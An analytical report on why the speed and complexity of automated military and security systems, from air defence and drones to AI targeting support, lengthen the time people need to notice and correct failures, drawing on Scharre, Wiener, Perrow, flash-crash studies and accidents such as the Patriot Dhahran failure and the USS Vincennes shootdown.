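# Speed and complexity of automated processes as a source of risk in military and security operations

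## What the risk is and where it arises

Armed forces and security agencies use automated processes to shoot down missiles, pick out targets, steer drones, watch for nuclear launches and keep intruders out of computer networks. An automated process is a sequence of steps that machines carry out without waiting for a person at each one. A sea mine, which explodes without anyone's approval, is an old example. Today's systems respond to far more kinds of input, often faster than a person can follow, and they run on software too large to test in every condition.

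This report examines the claim that speed and complexity together make failures harder to detect and correct. Speed increases the harm a failing system does each minute. Complexity prolongs the failure, because people need longer to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is and stop it. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) divides control over such a system into the ability to predict what it will do in the place where it operates and the ability to correct it when it does something else. Complexity makes the system harder to predict, and speed makes it harder to correct. The key quantity is correction time, the time from the start of a failure until a person's intervention takes effect. Scharre calls the harm a system can do in that time its damage potential. Tshilidzi Marwala makes a stronger claim in United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed*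 (2026), that in war a fast but opaque system is far more dangerous than a slightly slower one that people can interpret. He argues this in general terms and cites no accidents, so the evidence has to come from documented cases.

### From sensing to force

Any use of force follows roughly the same steps: a person or machine detects an object, identifies it, decides whether to attack, acts, and then assesses the result. Soldiers call this the kill chain, and a related model, the observe-orient-decide-act loop, describes the same cycle from the commander's side. Assessment is easy to neglect, but it is often where an error first shows. If the next attack starts before anyone has assessed the previous one, the same error can happen again.

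The number of steps that machines perform varies a good deal by field. Automated air defences can run the whole chain, including the shot, but Summers (2026) points out in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that they do so only within a narrow envelope and against parameters that a person has set beforehand. In target selection, software searches imagery and intercepted communications, identifies possible targets and ranks them, and a person then decides. Most military drones still have a human pilot, with software helping to navigate and recognise targets. In missile warning, satellites and radars detect a launch and computers work out its path, while officers judge whether the alarm is real and political leaders decide what to do. Cyber defence may be the most automated field, since ordinary security software blocks connections and quarantines files without human approval.

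Surroundings matter most at the identification step. In the essay *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, contrasts the sky with a street in a city at war. The sky holds few objects, and they move in fairly regular ways. On the street, a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but thinks close combat on the ground is beyond them. More data may narrow that gap further than he expects, but the contrast helps explain why armed forces automated air defence first.

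### Who can stop the machine

With a human *in the loop*, the machine performs a task, then waits for approval before it continues. A banking app works this way when it fills in a transfer and holds it until the customer presses "confirm". Scharre's military example is HARM, an American missile that steers itself towards the signals of a radar that a person has chosen.

When a human is *on the loop*, the machine keeps operating unless a person stops it. An everyday example is a self-driving car that still has a steering wheel and a brake. A military example is a ship's close-in gun, such as the American Phalanx, which in automatic mode tracks and fires on incoming missiles while a sailor stands by to stop it.

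Humans are *out of the loop* when they can't intervene in time. A thermostat in an empty house runs this way, and its owners learn whether it did what they wanted only when they come home. Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over a wide area, searches for radars and dives on one it finds, also runs this way. People set its search criteria, but nobody approves the particular radar it attacks.

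These labels describe the arrangement between a person and a device more than the device itself. Scharre notes that if the thermostat is connected to the internet, its owners are on the loop for as long as they are watching it from a phone. Speed can reduce a person's control. A brake gives an attentive driver real control over a slow car, but at highway speed in dense traffic, with the driver's attention elsewhere, Scharre calls it "merely the illusion of control". The type of control also doesn't show how complex a system is. A toaster, for example, needs no supervision, but it is simple and almost never surprises anyone.

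The Pentagon categorizes these systems differently, which causes some confusion. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the main American policy on the subject, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. This includes systems that a supervisor can override, so "autonomous" covers both on and out of the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. The policy requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop.

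Much of the current argument concerns decision-support systems, which gather data and recommend or rank options while a person formally decides. The paper *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) treats two uses of these systems separately, processing intelligence and nominating targets, because each brings its own difficulties. An error in processing intelligence produces a false statement that analysts may still question, while an error in nominating targets reaches the commander as a proposal to strike.

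The American directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, and it appears to exclude decision-support software that is separate from any weapon. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande call this a mistake in *Defining Autonomy* (2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They argue that the choice of what to strike is moving from the drone or missile into the software that directs it, and that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover that software. Their case rests partly on a forecast that such software will soon select and engage targets with no operator in the loop.

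All of these arrangements exist to prevent unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack. The Pentagon's definition also includes unacceptable levels of harm to bystanders. Because the basic definition depends on intention, it is awkward to apply when a crew misidentifies a target, which is a common error. Suppose a crew fires at a clinic, believing it is a barracks. It still makes sense to call the engagement unintended, because the crew meant to attack a barracks, but the weapon went where they sent it, so none of its instruments would register a fault.

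### Three sources of harm

Disasters that involve automation have different causes, which need different remedies, though people often describe them all as a machine going wrong. Sometimes the system malfunctions because a part breaks, a sensor ices over or a programmer has made a mistake. In other cases, the system works as designed, but in a situation its designers did not foresee. Scharre gives the example of eight F-22 fighters that lost all their onboard computers when they crossed the international date line, because testers had missed how the software would handle the crossing. The distinction is blurred, and an engineer could fairly call the F-22 case a bug.

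Harm can also follow from a deliberate human choice. In August 2009 Ramos had radio intercepts, reports from his snipers and confirmation from a machine-gun team, which all agreed. He authorised his men to fire. They engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. No machine had failed or made the decision. Other such choices involve no mistake, as when a commander sets loose criteria for targets or knowingly accepts a high number of civilian deaths.

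The Pentagon's definition of "failure" includes coding errors, jamming, decoys, human error and unanticipated battlefield situations. Grouping these together may suit an official who has to keep the total risk down, but it is less useful for judging the claim about speed and complexity, which applies differently to each source. Complexity should matter most when a system works as designed in the wrong situation. A malfunction in a simple machine tends to be obvious, but a system working as designed may raise no alarm, so its operators may have no sign of trouble until they see the damage. When the source is a person's deliberate choice, speed multiplies the effects of that choice. Extra time for checking helps if the decision rested on a false belief, as Ramos's did, but not if the person intended everything the decision involved.

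### Why armed forces want speed

In missile defence, the missile's speed and the distance at which radar can detect it limit the time available to respond. A ship whose radar stands 20 metres above the sea cannot detect a missile flying at 10 metres until it is about 31 kilometres away, because the curve of the Earth hides it. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile reaches the ship about 105 seconds later. At twice the speed of sound, it takes about 46 seconds. In that time the crew must detect the missile, identify it and fire an interceptor, which also needs time to reach it.

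The number of incoming weapons adds to the strain on defenders. Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones at Ukrainian cities in October 2025, by CSIS's count, or roughly 170 a day, along with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. In the US, an autonomous weapon normally needs approval from senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service, but the Department of Defense exempts supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles or vessels against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided they select only materiel targets, not people.

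The other main pressure is competition, since commanders want to finish their own cycle sooner when an opponent may act first. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI tools let leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react" and cut work that took hours or days to seconds. In the same remarks, reported by DefenseScoop, he said humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

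Other reasons for automating have little to do with reaction time. Most drones are useless once jamming cuts the link to their pilot. Automation could also reduce the number of people needed for a strike. According to CSIS, a strike by a single first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies through its camera, typically takes three to six people. Automation can also help limit harm to civilians and protected sites. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a white paper from a Harvard study group, describes warning systems that look for signs of either and can pause an attack if they find them.

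The physical argument for speed is much stronger than the competitive one. A crew that insists on approving every shot at an incoming missile may lose the ship. A headquarters that spends another hour reviewing a list of target buildings usually loses less, because the buildings will still be there. The delay still exposes it to whatever the enemy does in that hour, and that harm is sometimes great and often hard to estimate.

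### How far automation has gone

By late 2026 the largest change had come in decision support. The United States used the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir and running Anthropic's Claude, in its war with Iran that began on 28 February. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before it. That is about one target every 86 seconds, but the figure does not show how long anyone looked at each target, since planners usually prepare much of a first day's list before a war starts. The pace later slowed, though the White House still counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 340 a day, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The article also covers the bombing of a primary school in Minab on the first day.

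Drones have visibly changed war, but they are less autonomous than their numbers suggest. CSIS estimates that they fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, where automatic target recognition is routine. Bondar and Mande write that no country has fielded a drone that handles a whole mission alone, and that Russia's V2U comes closest. Later in the same paper they describe Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems", so even specialists evidently find it hard to say what counts as fully autonomous. At the other end of the range, AI in nuclear command is believed to be limited to support work such as maintenance and monitoring, according to The News's report on the 2026 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

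American policy is pushing towards more automation. In June, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) ordered faster adoption of military AI and gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. A new Autonomous Warfare Command is due to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027, according to a timetable reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September they doubted a person's signature would be enough to control such systems. Trump's memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed", but it sets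 no limit on how long the correction may take.

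## Speed: how much harm is done before anyone can act

A process is too fast only if it acts faster than people can correct it. A pocket calculator works in a tiny fraction of a second, but its speed does no harm because a wrong answer stays on the screen until somebody reads it. A process that takes months can still be too fast if nobody checks on it for a year. The useful measure of speed is how many actions a process completes before people can correct it.

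### Wiener and Samuel

The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that people can lose control of machines because they understand them too slowly. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) wrote that although people may eventually understand anything their machines do, they may not understand it until long after the machine has finished, when criticism is no use. He compared this to driving, where a car may hit a wall before the driver can see the danger and stop.

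Wiener added that people need both a brake and the information to know when to use it. He compared people who lack that information to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot feel where his limbs are. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory can ruin its owner without running at superhuman speed, because the unsold bottles only have to pile up before he learns that nobody wants them.

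He disputed the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Many had concluded from this belief that people could always step in and change what a machine did. As a counterexample, he cited checkers programs that learned from earlier games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat their programmer.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best-known program of that kind, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He insisted that, apart from the occasional malfunction, a machine puts out only what has been put into it, and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's or follow from them. In comments on another of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified"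 and complained of people "flaying the computer for man's failings".

Samuel was right that computers follow instructions, but his argument about where a machine's behaviour comes from doesn't answer Wiener's best point, which is about when people find out what that behaviour is. A program can follow every instruction correctly and still do a great deal of harm before its programmer realises that one of them was a mistake. The two men are closer on the remedy than Samuel's tone suggests. Wiener advised anyone starting a fast and irrevocable process to be quite sure beforehand that its purpose is what they really want, which puts the burden on the people who write the instructions.

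### Damage potential

An armed force can use Scharre's idea of damage potential to estimate the danger that worried Wiener for a particular weapon. It starts from inherent hazard, the harm that one wrong action can do in a given place. A 2,000-pound bomb is more hazardous than a Taser, and a weapon that targets people endangers civilians more than one that targets radars. Damage potential grows with the delay before correction, the rate at which the weapon engages targets, its magazine depth (the amount of ammunition it carries) and its geographic reach. Scharre contrasts an intercontinental bomber carrying 40,000 pounds of bombs with a small drone armed with a pistol. Both could be fully autonomous, but the bomber could do far more damage before anyone stopped it.

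The number of identical systems in use also matters, because they share the same software and its faults. People make many mistakes, but Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would all make the same one. So a weapon that makes mistakes less often than a person could still cause a much larger disaster when it does make one.

He illustrates this with four weapons that attack radars. Two exist, the HARM missile and the Harpy munition, and two are hypothetical drones. He supposes that all four use the same seeker and targeting software, and that a fault in the software makes it mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

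| Weapon | What a person approves | Time in the air | Wrong targets it could hit before a person can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | A launch at a particular radar | About 4.5 minutes | One |
| Semi-autonomous drone | Each target | Hours | One for each approval |
| Harpy | A launch into a wide area | More than 2.5 hours | One |
| Fully autonomous drone | A mission over a wide area | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles for |

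A HARM missile can hit the wrong object only if that object is within the seeker's limited view during a short flight, and the crew can stop firing if one missile goes astray. Harpy has much longer to find something it should not attack, and its operators may be unable to recall the ones already in the air. The semi-autonomous drone also searches a wide area, but a controller has to approve each target and can prevent another bad strike after seeing the first. The fully autonomous drone could keep striking the wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. Launching a Harpy is already a decision to use force, but a military could send a reusable, fully autonomous drone on patrol before any fighting began, leaving software to decide whether to start it.

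HARM flies much faster than Harpy but has less damage potential, because it can act for less time and over a smaller area without a new human decision. The comparison assumes that human approval involves real judgement, which Scharre notes requires the controller to have enough information. If the controller would approve anything the software proposed, the semi-autonomous drone would be little safer than the fully autonomous one.

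### A simple formula

Most of these factors fit into one line. It simplifies Scharre's account, and he does not give it himself:

**harm = harm per action × actions per minute × correction time**

The harm one system can do is limited, because it eventually runs out of ammunition, fuel or targets within reach. If several systems have the same fault and keep running for the same length of time, the harm is multiplied by the number of systems.

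The formula assumes that every action during the failure is wrong and that the rate stays constant. It also leaves out the harm that switching a system off can cause, such as letting a real missile through. It is of little use where a single action would be catastrophic, such as a nuclear launch triggered by a false alarm, because the rate then hardly matters.

Correction time is the time people take to notice that something is wrong, diagnose the cause, decide what to do and act. Noticing takes longer if no alarm sounds, and diagnosis takes longer if the system is hard to understand. A decision may have to wait for an officer with the authority to make it, and an order to stop may have to travel over a poor radio link. Sometimes people can skip the diagnosis, stop everything and investigate afterwards, which works well if stopping does little harm. But an air-defence crew who may be under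 attack have to work out whether the targets are real before they can safely cease fire.

A hypothetical battery carries 16 interceptors and fires one at each target. A software fault makes the battery classify friendly aircraft as incoming missiles, and it engages two of them a minute. The crew needs 30 seconds to notice, 60 to diagnose the fault, 20 to decide and 10 to act, for a total correction time of two minutes.

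| Case | Engagements per minute | Correction time | Wrong engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 2 minutes | 4 |
| Double the rate | 4 | 2 minutes | 8 |
| Double the diagnosis time | 2 | 3 minutes | 6 |
| Double both | 4 | 3 minutes | 12 |

Doubling the rate adds four wrong engagements, and doubling the diagnosis time adds two. Making both changes brings the total to twelve, two more than if their effects simply added up, because the battery also fires twice as fast during the extra minute of diagnosis. In this sense, speed and complexity multiply. A battery with only eight interceptors would stop at eight wrong engagements, while three batteries with the same fault would make 36. A better stop button would help very little, since cutting the ten seconds for acting to zero would prevent only a third of one engagement at the original rate.

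The example illustrates the claim but doesn't prove it, because the formula assumes the multiplication. Evidence is needed to establish whether complexity lengthens diagnosis and whether real systems keep acting at full speed while they fail. The known failures in air defence have been smaller than the one imagined here. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in separate incidents, not in one long burst.

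### Price jumps faster than a human reaction

Stock markets offer far more data than air defence does on what happens when machines act faster than people can. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, a 2012 preprint of a 2013 journal article, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden jumps. The data came from Nanex, an American firm that records prices to the millisecond across many exchanges. They counted a jump if the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8 percent, all in under 1.5 seconds.

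They found 18,520 such events, or about 14 per trading day. Some were very large. *Brave new world*, Johnson and Zhao's review for the British government, describes one from 1 October 2010, when shares in the computer maker Supermicro rose 26 percent in 25 milliseconds. No one could have reacted in that time. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate, and in many activities a person needs at least about a second to notice a signal and physically respond.

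Johnson and colleagues also found that price crashes and spikes of different lengths followed different statistical patterns. The sizes of those that lasted more than a second fitted a power law, a distribution common in financial markets in which larger events are steadily rarer but very large ones still occur. The fit broke down when they included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or spikes shorter than about 950. They interpret this as a change from a market in which both people and machines set prices to one in which only machines do.

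Their explanation is crowding. In their model, each trader looks at the last *m* price movements and picks one of 2^(*m*+1) strategies. An algorithm that has to act within milliseconds can take in only a little information, so *m* is small. If *m* is 3, 160 traders share 16 strategies, so an average of ten use each one and buy or sell together without having planned to. Price swings then grow in proportion to the number of traders instead of its square root, so four times as many traders make the swings four times as large instead of twice as large. The result resembles Scharre's fleet of identical weapons, except that the traders have arrived at the same behaviour independently.

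The price data do not show who was trading, though, so they cannot confirm the model. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that other explanations are possible, and several researchers have since offered some. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) blames market rules and the splitting of trade among many exchanges, especially the use of intermarket sweep orders, which an exchange can fill at once without checking for better prices elsewhere.

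If the jumps came from algorithms reacting to one another, each should consist of many small steps. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, looked for those steps in 5,529 events from 2007 and 2008. In nearly 60 percent of cases, a single order moved the quoted price by at least 0.5 percent. In more than 40 percent, one order produced the whole 0.8 percent change. Their data were accurate only to the second, which is a serious limitation for events this short. But Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, used much finer data from 2014 and 2021 and again found large single jumps. They also found that the gap between buying and selling prices tended to widen before an event, which suggests that few people were offering to trade and that one ordinary order could therefore move the price a long way.

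Henrichs and colleagues counted 526 events in 100 heavily traded stocks in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, but the increase is weak evidence that faster machines are making markets steadily less stable. A third of the 2021 events happened on one day, 28 January, mostly in American Airlines shares during a short squeeze, when traders who had bet against the stock rushed to buy it back.

The later studies make it doubtful that machines reacting to one another cause most of these jumps. They do not show that people cause them either, since an algorithm can also place a large order. Whatever sets off a jump, it is over before anyone can step in. The harm is usually small. *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* notes that mini flash crashes directly affect single stocks and not whole markets. Exchanges can also cancel trades afterwards, as they did after the much larger flash crash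 of 2010, but a missile strike cannot be undone.

Johnson and Zhao also argue that an attentive trader could, in principle, press a stop button in time to halt anything that lasts longer than about a second. That is too optimistic for most failures. One second is better understood as the minimum a person could need, because it covers noticing and acting but leaves almost no time to diagnose the problem or decide what to do. When faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital began sending unwanted orders in 2012, the firm took about 45 minutes to stop it.

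### Does automation buy time?

A defender of military AI could reply that speed helps the people in charge, because when a threat leaves them a fixed amount of time, any time software saves on analysis is time they can spend thinking. In the earlier example, a ship has 105 seconds before a missile arrives. If the crew takes 60 seconds to identify the missile and the interceptor needs 30 seconds to launch and reach it, the crew has 15 seconds to decide. If software could identify the missile in ten seconds, the crew would have 65.

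AI could also provide earlier warning. In an October 2025 podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre suggested that better surveillance might make surprise attacks harder to carry out. American intelligence exposed Russia's preparations before the invasion of Ukraine, and drones over the front now make it difficult for either side to gather troops unseen. Days of warning would be worth far more than the seconds saved aboard the ship. But Scharre is wary of software that tries to predict a surprise attack, because nobody knows what data to train it on or how to test whether it works. Leaders who received a warning they couldn't check would have more time but little basis for a decision.

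The argument holds when something outside a headquarters' control sets the deadline and the staff use the time they save to think rather than to attack more targets. A team with eight hours to review 100 targets can spend almost five minutes on each. If software produces 1,000 targets in the same period and the team does not grow, each gets 29 seconds. The American campaign in Iran may be closer to the second case, given its tenfold rise in daily targets.

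Competition makes it harder to keep the time saved. Scharre told Rodriguez that armed forces could enter an arms race in speed, in which even those that would rather keep people involved have to match a faster opponent. He compared it with high-frequency trading and said he did not know how anyone could limit the speed of war in practice. He also said that armed forces still have choices about how they use the technology, so the race is not inevitable.

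Giving a commander more time to decide does not necessarily shorten the time needed to correct a failure. An extra minute may help the commander avoid a bad order. But if the order is good and the weapon fails afterwards, the crew still has to notice the failure and find its cause.

The other reply is that machines can catch errors faster than people can. This is often true, and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shows both the benefit and its limits. By Scharre's account, automatic safety systems shut down the turbines, started emergency pumps and halted the nuclear chain reaction within 13 seconds of the first fault. No human crew could have acted that fast. But two valves were in the wrong position, and the instruments that should have shown this either failed or were hidden from view. The operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed and two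 hours and 20 minutes to discover that the other was stuck open. The stuck valve was itself a safety device that had opened automatically to relieve pressure and then failed to close.

Machines correct errors quickly when designers have foreseen the fault, a working sensor can detect it and the right response is known in advance. Share prices roughly illustrate how uneven fast correction can be when nobody has planned for the event. Braun and colleagues found that about a quarter of the price jumps they studied had almost completely reversed after a single trade. But from about the thirtieth trade onwards, about 30 percent had still recovered less than a fifth of the change.

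Automatic checks can be worthwhile even if they make the remaining failures harder to understand. Suppose ten faults would each cause one unit of harm. A check stops nine of them immediately but complicates the system, so the tenth takes twice as long to diagnose and causes two units. Total harm falls from ten units to about two, but the worst accident becomes twice as bad. A trading firm would probably accept that trade-off, but it is harder to justify for a missile battery if twice the harm means shooting down two airliners instead of one.

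## Complexity: why failures cannot all be foreseen

Engineers can build checks only for faults that someone has thought of. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems a few dangerous faults will always get past the checks, however careful the engineers are. His main example was the accident at Three Mile Island.

### Perrow's argument

Perrow compared systems on two scales, interactive complexity and coupling. In a system with high interactive complexity, the parts can affect one another in ways its designers and operators did not foresee. This is common where one part does several jobs, where separate parts share a power supply or a data link, and where operators have to infer what is happening from indirect readings. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so quickly and rigidly that there is little slack for stopping a fault from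 spreading. In a loosely coupled system, people can wait, change the order of the work or use a substitute.

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple interactions** | Post office | Dam |
| **Complex interactions** | University | Nuclear power plant |

A university is full of unforeseen interactions, since a change to one department's timetable can upset several others, but most of the muddle can wait until Monday. A dam can fail in minutes, but engineers know most of the ways it can happen. Perrow worried about systems like the nuclear plant, which are both complex and tightly coupled. His argument has five steps:

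1. No part, procedure or operator is perfect, so small failures happen all the time.
2. In a complex system, small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw, because there are too many possible combinations to examine.
3. Operators will at first misread such a combination, since their instruments and training reflect the failures that designers expected.
4. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before the operators have worked out what it is.
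5. Extra safety devices do not solve the problem, because each one is another part that can fail and affect the rest.

He concluded that such a system will sooner or later have a serious accident. He called such accidents "normal" because they arise from the nature of the system, not because they happen often. He thought society should give up both nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

Perrow's claim about safety devices is the weakest step in his argument, since a device may prevent far more harm than it adds. The existence of unforeseen combinations also does not show that a dangerous one will occur while the system is in service, so the accident he expects "sooner or later" may never happen. Perrow also gave no reliable way to measure complexity or coupling, so his defenders can attribute a long safe record to luck. Still, if he is right about how operators misread unfamiliar combinations,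 complexity does make failures take longer to diagnose.

Perrow also argued that tightly coupled systems need central control, because there is no time to debate and one unit's improvisation could upset another's plans. But in a complex system, the people closest to a strange fault are the most likely to understand it, so they need the freedom to depart from the plan. Perrow thought no organisation could provide both at once. The US Navy tries to through "command by negation", in which subordinates act on their commander's general intent unless the commander countermands them. This gives local crews speed and discretion, but it is safe only if the commander can see a mistake coming in time to forbid it.

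### Why testing runs out

Suppose a weapon's software depends on 30 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the data link is working or whether a second radar is tracking the same aircraft. There are 2^30 combinations, or about 1.07 billion. At one test a second, trying them all would take 34 years. With ten more conditions, it would take almost 35,000 years.

Testing is less hopeless than these numbers suggest. In 2004 Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology examined failures in several kinds of software, including web browsers and medical devices. They found that failures usually required only one or two conditions to coincide, and never more than about six. Eight well-chosen tests can cover every combination of values for any two of 30 yes-or-no conditions.

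Testers can try only combinations of the conditions they have listed, and nobody on the F-22 programme had properly checked what would happen when the aircraft crossed the International Date Line. The order of events can also matter, and ten events can happen in more than 3.6 million orders.

Rare errors are also hard to rule out by testing. To be 95 percent confident that a system's error rate is no higher than *p*, testers need about 3/*p* consecutive trials without an error. Showing that a missile battery picks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 engagements would therefore take about 3,000 faultless trials in realistic conditions. No army can afford that many live firings. Simulations are affordable, but they contain only the situations that someone programmed into them.

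### What neural networks add

In a conventional program, people write the rules. A neural network gets its behaviour from training, in which a computer adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network's outputs match a large set of examples. Nobody writes the resulting rule, so engineers cannot look it up in the code. Researchers have become better at identifying what parts of a network respond to, but they still cannot list all the situations in which it will fail.

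Image-recognition networks make some errors that no person would make. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues altered photographs too slightly for people to notice, and networks misidentified the objects in them. Other networks trained on different data often misidentified the same altered pictures. In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune generated patterns that looked to people like television static, and a network labelled them as familiar objects with more than 99 percent confidence. The network's confidence scores therefore did not reveal its errors.

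Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes how engineers from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days training a system to detect people by having US Marines walk around in front of it. The engineers then challenged eight Marines to reach the system undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The system detected none of them.

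Any human sentry would have noticed the box. The engineers did not know the system's limits until someone exceeded them. Newer networks have learned from far more data and would be harder to fool this way, but that problem remains. A radar has a stated range, whereas a network's score of 99 percent on a test shows only that it works in situations like those in the test, and an enemy has every reason to create different ones. As networks improve, errors become rarer, so testers need more trials to find those that remain.

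A person and a neural network can catch each other's mistakes if they rarely make the same ones. But supervisors often anticipate a colleague's mistakes by imagining what might confuse them in the colleague's position, and this works poorly with a network. A network's errors are also harder to diagnose. Investigators can usually trace a conventional program's error to a rule and rewrite it, but after a network's error they may find only that its training included few similar cases. Retraining may fix the fault but change the network's behaviour in other situations.

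### Three rival explanations

Perrow's best-known opponents, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, looked for complex, tightly coupled organisations that seldom have accidents. In the 1980s they studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power, and their work became known as high-reliability organisation theory. They attributed good safety records to constant training, close attention to small failures, overlapping checks and a habit of passing authority to whoever knows most when the pace rises. On a carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor can call off a landing. If shifting authority in this way works, an organisation can be centralised at some times and decentralised at others, and the conflict Perrow saw between the two is less severe than he thought.

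The researchers chose organisations that already had good records, so it is hard to prove that these habits caused them. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, adds in *Machine Failing* (2024) that safety did not have to compete with other aims in many of the military operations they studied, such as flying outside combat.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a control problem. *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) describes a controller, either a person or a program, that issues commands, receives feedback and relies on a model of whatever it controls. If that model no longer matches reality, an accident can happen without any part breaking. The sensors and software on NASA's Mars Polar Lander worked as specified, but the craft was probably lost in 1999 because the software registered the jolt of the unfolding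 legs as a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

Leveson's approach contains a good reply to Perrow. Engineers don't have to foresee every route to a disaster if they can block the disaster itself. A naval gun, for instance, can have a stop that prevents it from firing while it points at its own ship, whatever made it point there. This works well when designers can state the forbidden outcome in terms a machine can measure. A rule against firing at friendly aircraft is harder to enforce because it depends on identifying them correctly, and such attacks usually happen because identification has failed.

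Ding examines an earlier stage, when armed forces buy software. The usual American method is the "waterfall", in which contractors write the requirements, design the system, build it, test it and hand it over, in that order. They consult users mainly at the end, when big changes are expensive. He argues that this produces confusing displays, leaves hazards undiscovered and makes known hazards too costly to fix. According to a study of military aviation mishaps that he cites, 70 to 90 percent of safety-related decisions are made at the concept stage.

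In 1991, a Patriot battery failed to stop an Iraqi Scud missile at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and the missile killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second and stored that fraction slightly inaccurately, so its clock drifted. After about 100 hours of continuous running, the error was a third of a second, long enough for a Scud to travel more than half a kilometre. Specialists had already written a patch for the fault, but did not rush to release it because they did not expect crews to run the system for so long without restarting it.

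Ding concludes that this was not a normal accident, since people understood the cause, and that better organisation in the Army could not have prevented it. The second conclusion goes too far, because a one-sentence instruction to crews to restart the system every few hours might have saved those soldiers. According to a 1992 report by the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of Congress, Patriot users had received a warning about "very long run times" that did not specify how long was too long.

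He has better evidence against relying on crews to improvise. In 2017 the destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Its captain had been running the navigation system in backup mode, partly because he could not understand some of the system's automatic functions. Backup mode removed built-in safeguards and let crew in different parts of the ship take over the steering.

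As a contrast, Ding cites the software that planned American flights out of Kabul in 2021. Kessel Run, an Air Force unit that develops software in constant contact with its users, built it. When the number of flights overloaded the software, the team made several fixes in 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that this was one success in one short operation. The waterfall method also produced most of the military software that has never killed anyone by mistake, so the method cannot by itself explain why one ship or battery has an accident and another does not.

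### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian speedboats in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz. Its Aegis combat system, then one of the most advanced in the world, tracked and classified aircraft automatically and could also run the firing sequence. Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The crew of the *Vincennes* mistook it for an F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards them, when it was climbing. They decided to fire about four minutes after it appeared on the ship's radar. The ship fired two missiles, which destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

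The Navy's investigation, known as the Fogarty report, found that Aegis had supplied correct altitude data throughout. The altitude display therefore does not support the lesson drawn by an analyst interviewed by the American Homefront Project (2025), that "what you see on the screen can sometimes be deceptive". It is harder to explain why several people believed the aircraft was descending.

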